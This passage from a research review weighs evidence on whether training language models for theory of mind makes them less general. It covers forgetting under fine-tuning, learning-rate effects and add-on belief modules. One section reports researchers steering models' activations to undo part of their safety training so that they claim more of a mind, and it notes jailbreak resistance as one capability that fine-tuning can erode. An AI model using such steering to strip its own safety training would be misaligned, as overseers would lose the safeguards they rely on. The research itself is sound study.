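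But the two methods also used very different settings. Lu and colleagues set the learning rate to 0.00001 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.0000005 for reinforcement learning, a twentyfold difference. Learning rates are not strictly comparable between methods, but the rate matters a great deal within supervised fine-tuning. *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) found that a smaller learning rate greatly reduced the loss of general ability while the model learned its new subject about as well. Lin, Wang and colleagues also tested several other remedies, including averaging models, training only a small set of added parameters, and their own method, which changes how much each word counts in training. Their method gave the best balance, but none of the remedies removed the trade-off completely.

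Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, challenge the on-policy explanation. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools and compared two training settings. The one with the lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier performance. The tool test has only 97 questions, so 1.03 points is about one question. They also found a setting for supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B that matched the gain from reinforcement learning and caused essentially no forgetting.

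Their explanation for the smaller batches is that a model updates its parameters once per batch, so smaller batches give more updates from the same data, and a model that learns in small steps needs more of them. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned on 3,200 examples in batches of 256, which gives only about 12 updates per pass through the data. Lowering the learning rate alone might have left their model with too little training on beliefs, so the obvious experiment would lower both the learning rate and the batch size.

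Joshi and colleagues also tested self-distillation fine-tuning, an on-policy method in which a copy of the model that has seen the right answer guides the model through its own attempts. This method was less sensitive to the settings than ordinary fine-tuning, but the model could still forget a lot when they chose settings only for the best score on the new task.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports a contrary result for Qwen3-14B-Base trained on reasoning examples at two learning rates.

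| Training | General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Higher rate, one pass | 69.3 | 54.3 |
| Lower rate, one pass | 58.6 | 40.5 |
| Lower rate, two passes | 69.4 | 41.6 |

After one training pass, the model with the lower learning rate had lost more on both tests. A second pass raised its general knowledge score above the original level but hardly improved its ability to follow instructions. Some of the damage from a low learning rate may therefore be temporary, appearing only when training stops too early. The experiment started from a base model, whereas Lu and colleagues used instruction-tuned models, so the two are not closely comparable. A developer can't assume that a low learning rate will preserve a model's older abilities.

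### What a wide before-and-after test looks like

Joshi and colleagues measured forgetting in nine areas: coding, following instructions, factual accuracy, general knowledge, common sense, identifying what pronouns refer to, mathematics, resistance to jailbreaks, and refusal of harmful requests. Nobody seems to have published comparable tests for a model trained on theory of mind.

They score each version of a model by adding two changes:

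U = Δ_new + Δ_old

Δ_new is the change in accuracy on the new task, and Δ_old is the average change across the nine areas. Their sum makes the claim of a net loss precise, since U is negative when the loss outweighs the gain. A developer also needs to look at each area separately, because a fall of 27 points in one area lowers the average by only 3 if the other eight stay the same.

The theory-of-mind studies allow only a crude version of this calculation, using one test instead of nine. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B in percentage points.

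| Training | Gain | Loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, Lu and colleagues | +54.0 on fourth-order questions | −0.5 on GSM8K | +53.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, Lu and colleagues | +65.2 on fourth-order questions | about −90 on GSM8K | about −25 |
| Reinforcement learning on ExploreToM, Zhong and colleagues | +32.3 on ExploreToM | −8.3 on Hi-ToM | +24.0 |

Only the supervised fine-tuning has a negative total. But the totals give a point on every test equal weight, which is hard to defend for the last row. If the model learned little more than ExploreToM's shortcuts, the gain should count as close to zero, leaving only the loss of 8.3 points. Shortcuts also solve many fourth-order questions, so the gains on those are open to the same doubt. Whether the training is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on how much of the gain reflects theory of mind rather than shortcuts.

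### Separating theory of mind from attributing minds

If related abilities are tangled together in a model, changing one should disturb the others. Kim, Street and colleagues tested this in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (March 2026) for two abilities that seem closely connected: working out what somebody believes, and judging whether something has a mind at all, which is called mind-attribution. They studied Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Safety training makes such models, among other things, less inclined to claim that they are conscious. The researchers altered the models' internal activity to undo part of that training.

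The altered models attributed much more of a mind to themselves, and also to chatbots, robots, animals and natural things such as the ocean. Their scores on three theory-of-mind benchmarks and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, did not change significantly. The largest change was a fall of about 4 points on Hi-ToM, which came close to statistical significance (p = 0.063).

The same researchers published a follow-up in July, *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026). The models' average rating of their own minds rose from 2.17 to 4.77 out of 10, while Hi-ToM scores rose by only 0.17 points and MMLU scores stayed the same. The researchers also looked for internal directions that correspond to safety, mind-attribution and theory of mind in Llama-3-8B. Instruction tuning had made the mind-attribution direction more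 opposed to the safety direction, but had not significantly changed the relation between safety and theory of mind.

This finding weakens the idea that changing one mind-related ability must affect all the related ones. It is less useful for judging theory-of-mind training, because nobody trained these models on belief questions, and theory of mind was the ability that stayed the same. The separation also may not hold for all language models. According to the July paper, suppressing claims of self-consciousness made all the models the researchers first examined worse at theory of mind, and this changed as developers released newer models. The researchers call the separation an engineering accomplishment.

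### How strong each claim is

The strength of the evidence depends on what "less general" means, and nearly all of it comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters.

| Claim | Support | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No gain elsewhere | Moderate for small models trained on common benchmarks; false as a general rule | Sarangi and Salam found little reliable transfer, but Wu and colleagues' two Social-R1 models improved on all six unfamiliar tests |
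| Loss on other belief tasks | Strong for some training data | Training on ExploreToM lowered Hi-ToM scores in two separate studies, and training only on fourth-order questions lowered first-order accuracy |
| Loss of general ability | Weak for reinforcement learning; strong for one way of fine-tuning on bare answers | The only direct evidence is one mathematics test, and research on other subjects suggests that different settings could prevent much of the loss |

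The first claim is the least worrying. A model that learns only to answer questions about marbles has improved less than its scores suggest, but it is no less general than before.

### Whether a built-in belief model narrows a system

The argument also applies to system design, because a belief module or prompting procedure fixes in advance which mental states the system can represent and often when it considers them. Doering and colleagues' pedestrian model, for example, is limited to a fixed list of places. A system designed around where people think objects are has no obvious way to represent embarrassment or indecision.

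Wagner and colleagues criticise add-on modules, like benchmarks, for skipping the decision about how deeply to reason about other minds. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* points out that SimToM and Decompose-ToM rely on predefined procedures and on the strength of the underlying model, and that such methods do little for smaller models. The paper predicts that training could ultimately achieve better performance, although its own experiments found almost no transfer from training.

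Riemer and colleagues also draw on research on decision-making, which finds that systems that learn to predict and act together often do better than systems that first learn to predict and then choose an action, because some prediction errors matter much more than others. Training a separate module to get every belief right may waste effort on beliefs that don't affect what the agent should do.

A good reply to this argument is that some facts about minds hold almost everywhere. For example, what people believe depends on what they have seen and heard, whether the belief is about a marble, a library's opening hours or a train delay. A system with that structure built in does not have to relearn it from every dataset, and it has less opportunity to learn a shortcut based on the last container mentioned.

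Zhong and colleagues provide some evidence for the reply. They ran SimToM and AutoToM on Qwen2.5-7B, or on its vision version for the benchmarks with video, without further training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the results of reinforcement learning for comparison.

| Test | Model alone | SimToM | AutoToM | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM | 46.4 | 49.7 | 56.9 | 89.1 |
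| MMToM-QA | 45.0 | 50.6 | 56.9 | 83.3 |
| MuMA-ToM | 43.3 | 49.6 | 59.1 | 81.1 |

AutoToM added between 10 and 16 points, so structure can help a fairly small model. OpenToM is the best test of an unfamiliar case because it was not one of the five benchmarks in AutoToM's original evaluation. Accuracy on OpenToM rose even for questions about a character's attitude, from 36% to 43%, but there were only about 100 such questions, so this rise could be due to chance.

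Training achieved far more, but on questions from the datasets used for training. Comparing a trained model with a structured one on a dataset new to both would settle the dispute. The closest available figure is for the model trained on OpenToM, which gained only 2.9 points on ToMATO's dialogues.

The objection still partly applies when a design is too rigid, as when AutoToM had to use one standard model for every question. But a developer can switch off such a procedure wherever it gives worse answers, which is much easier than restoring an ability that training has damaged.
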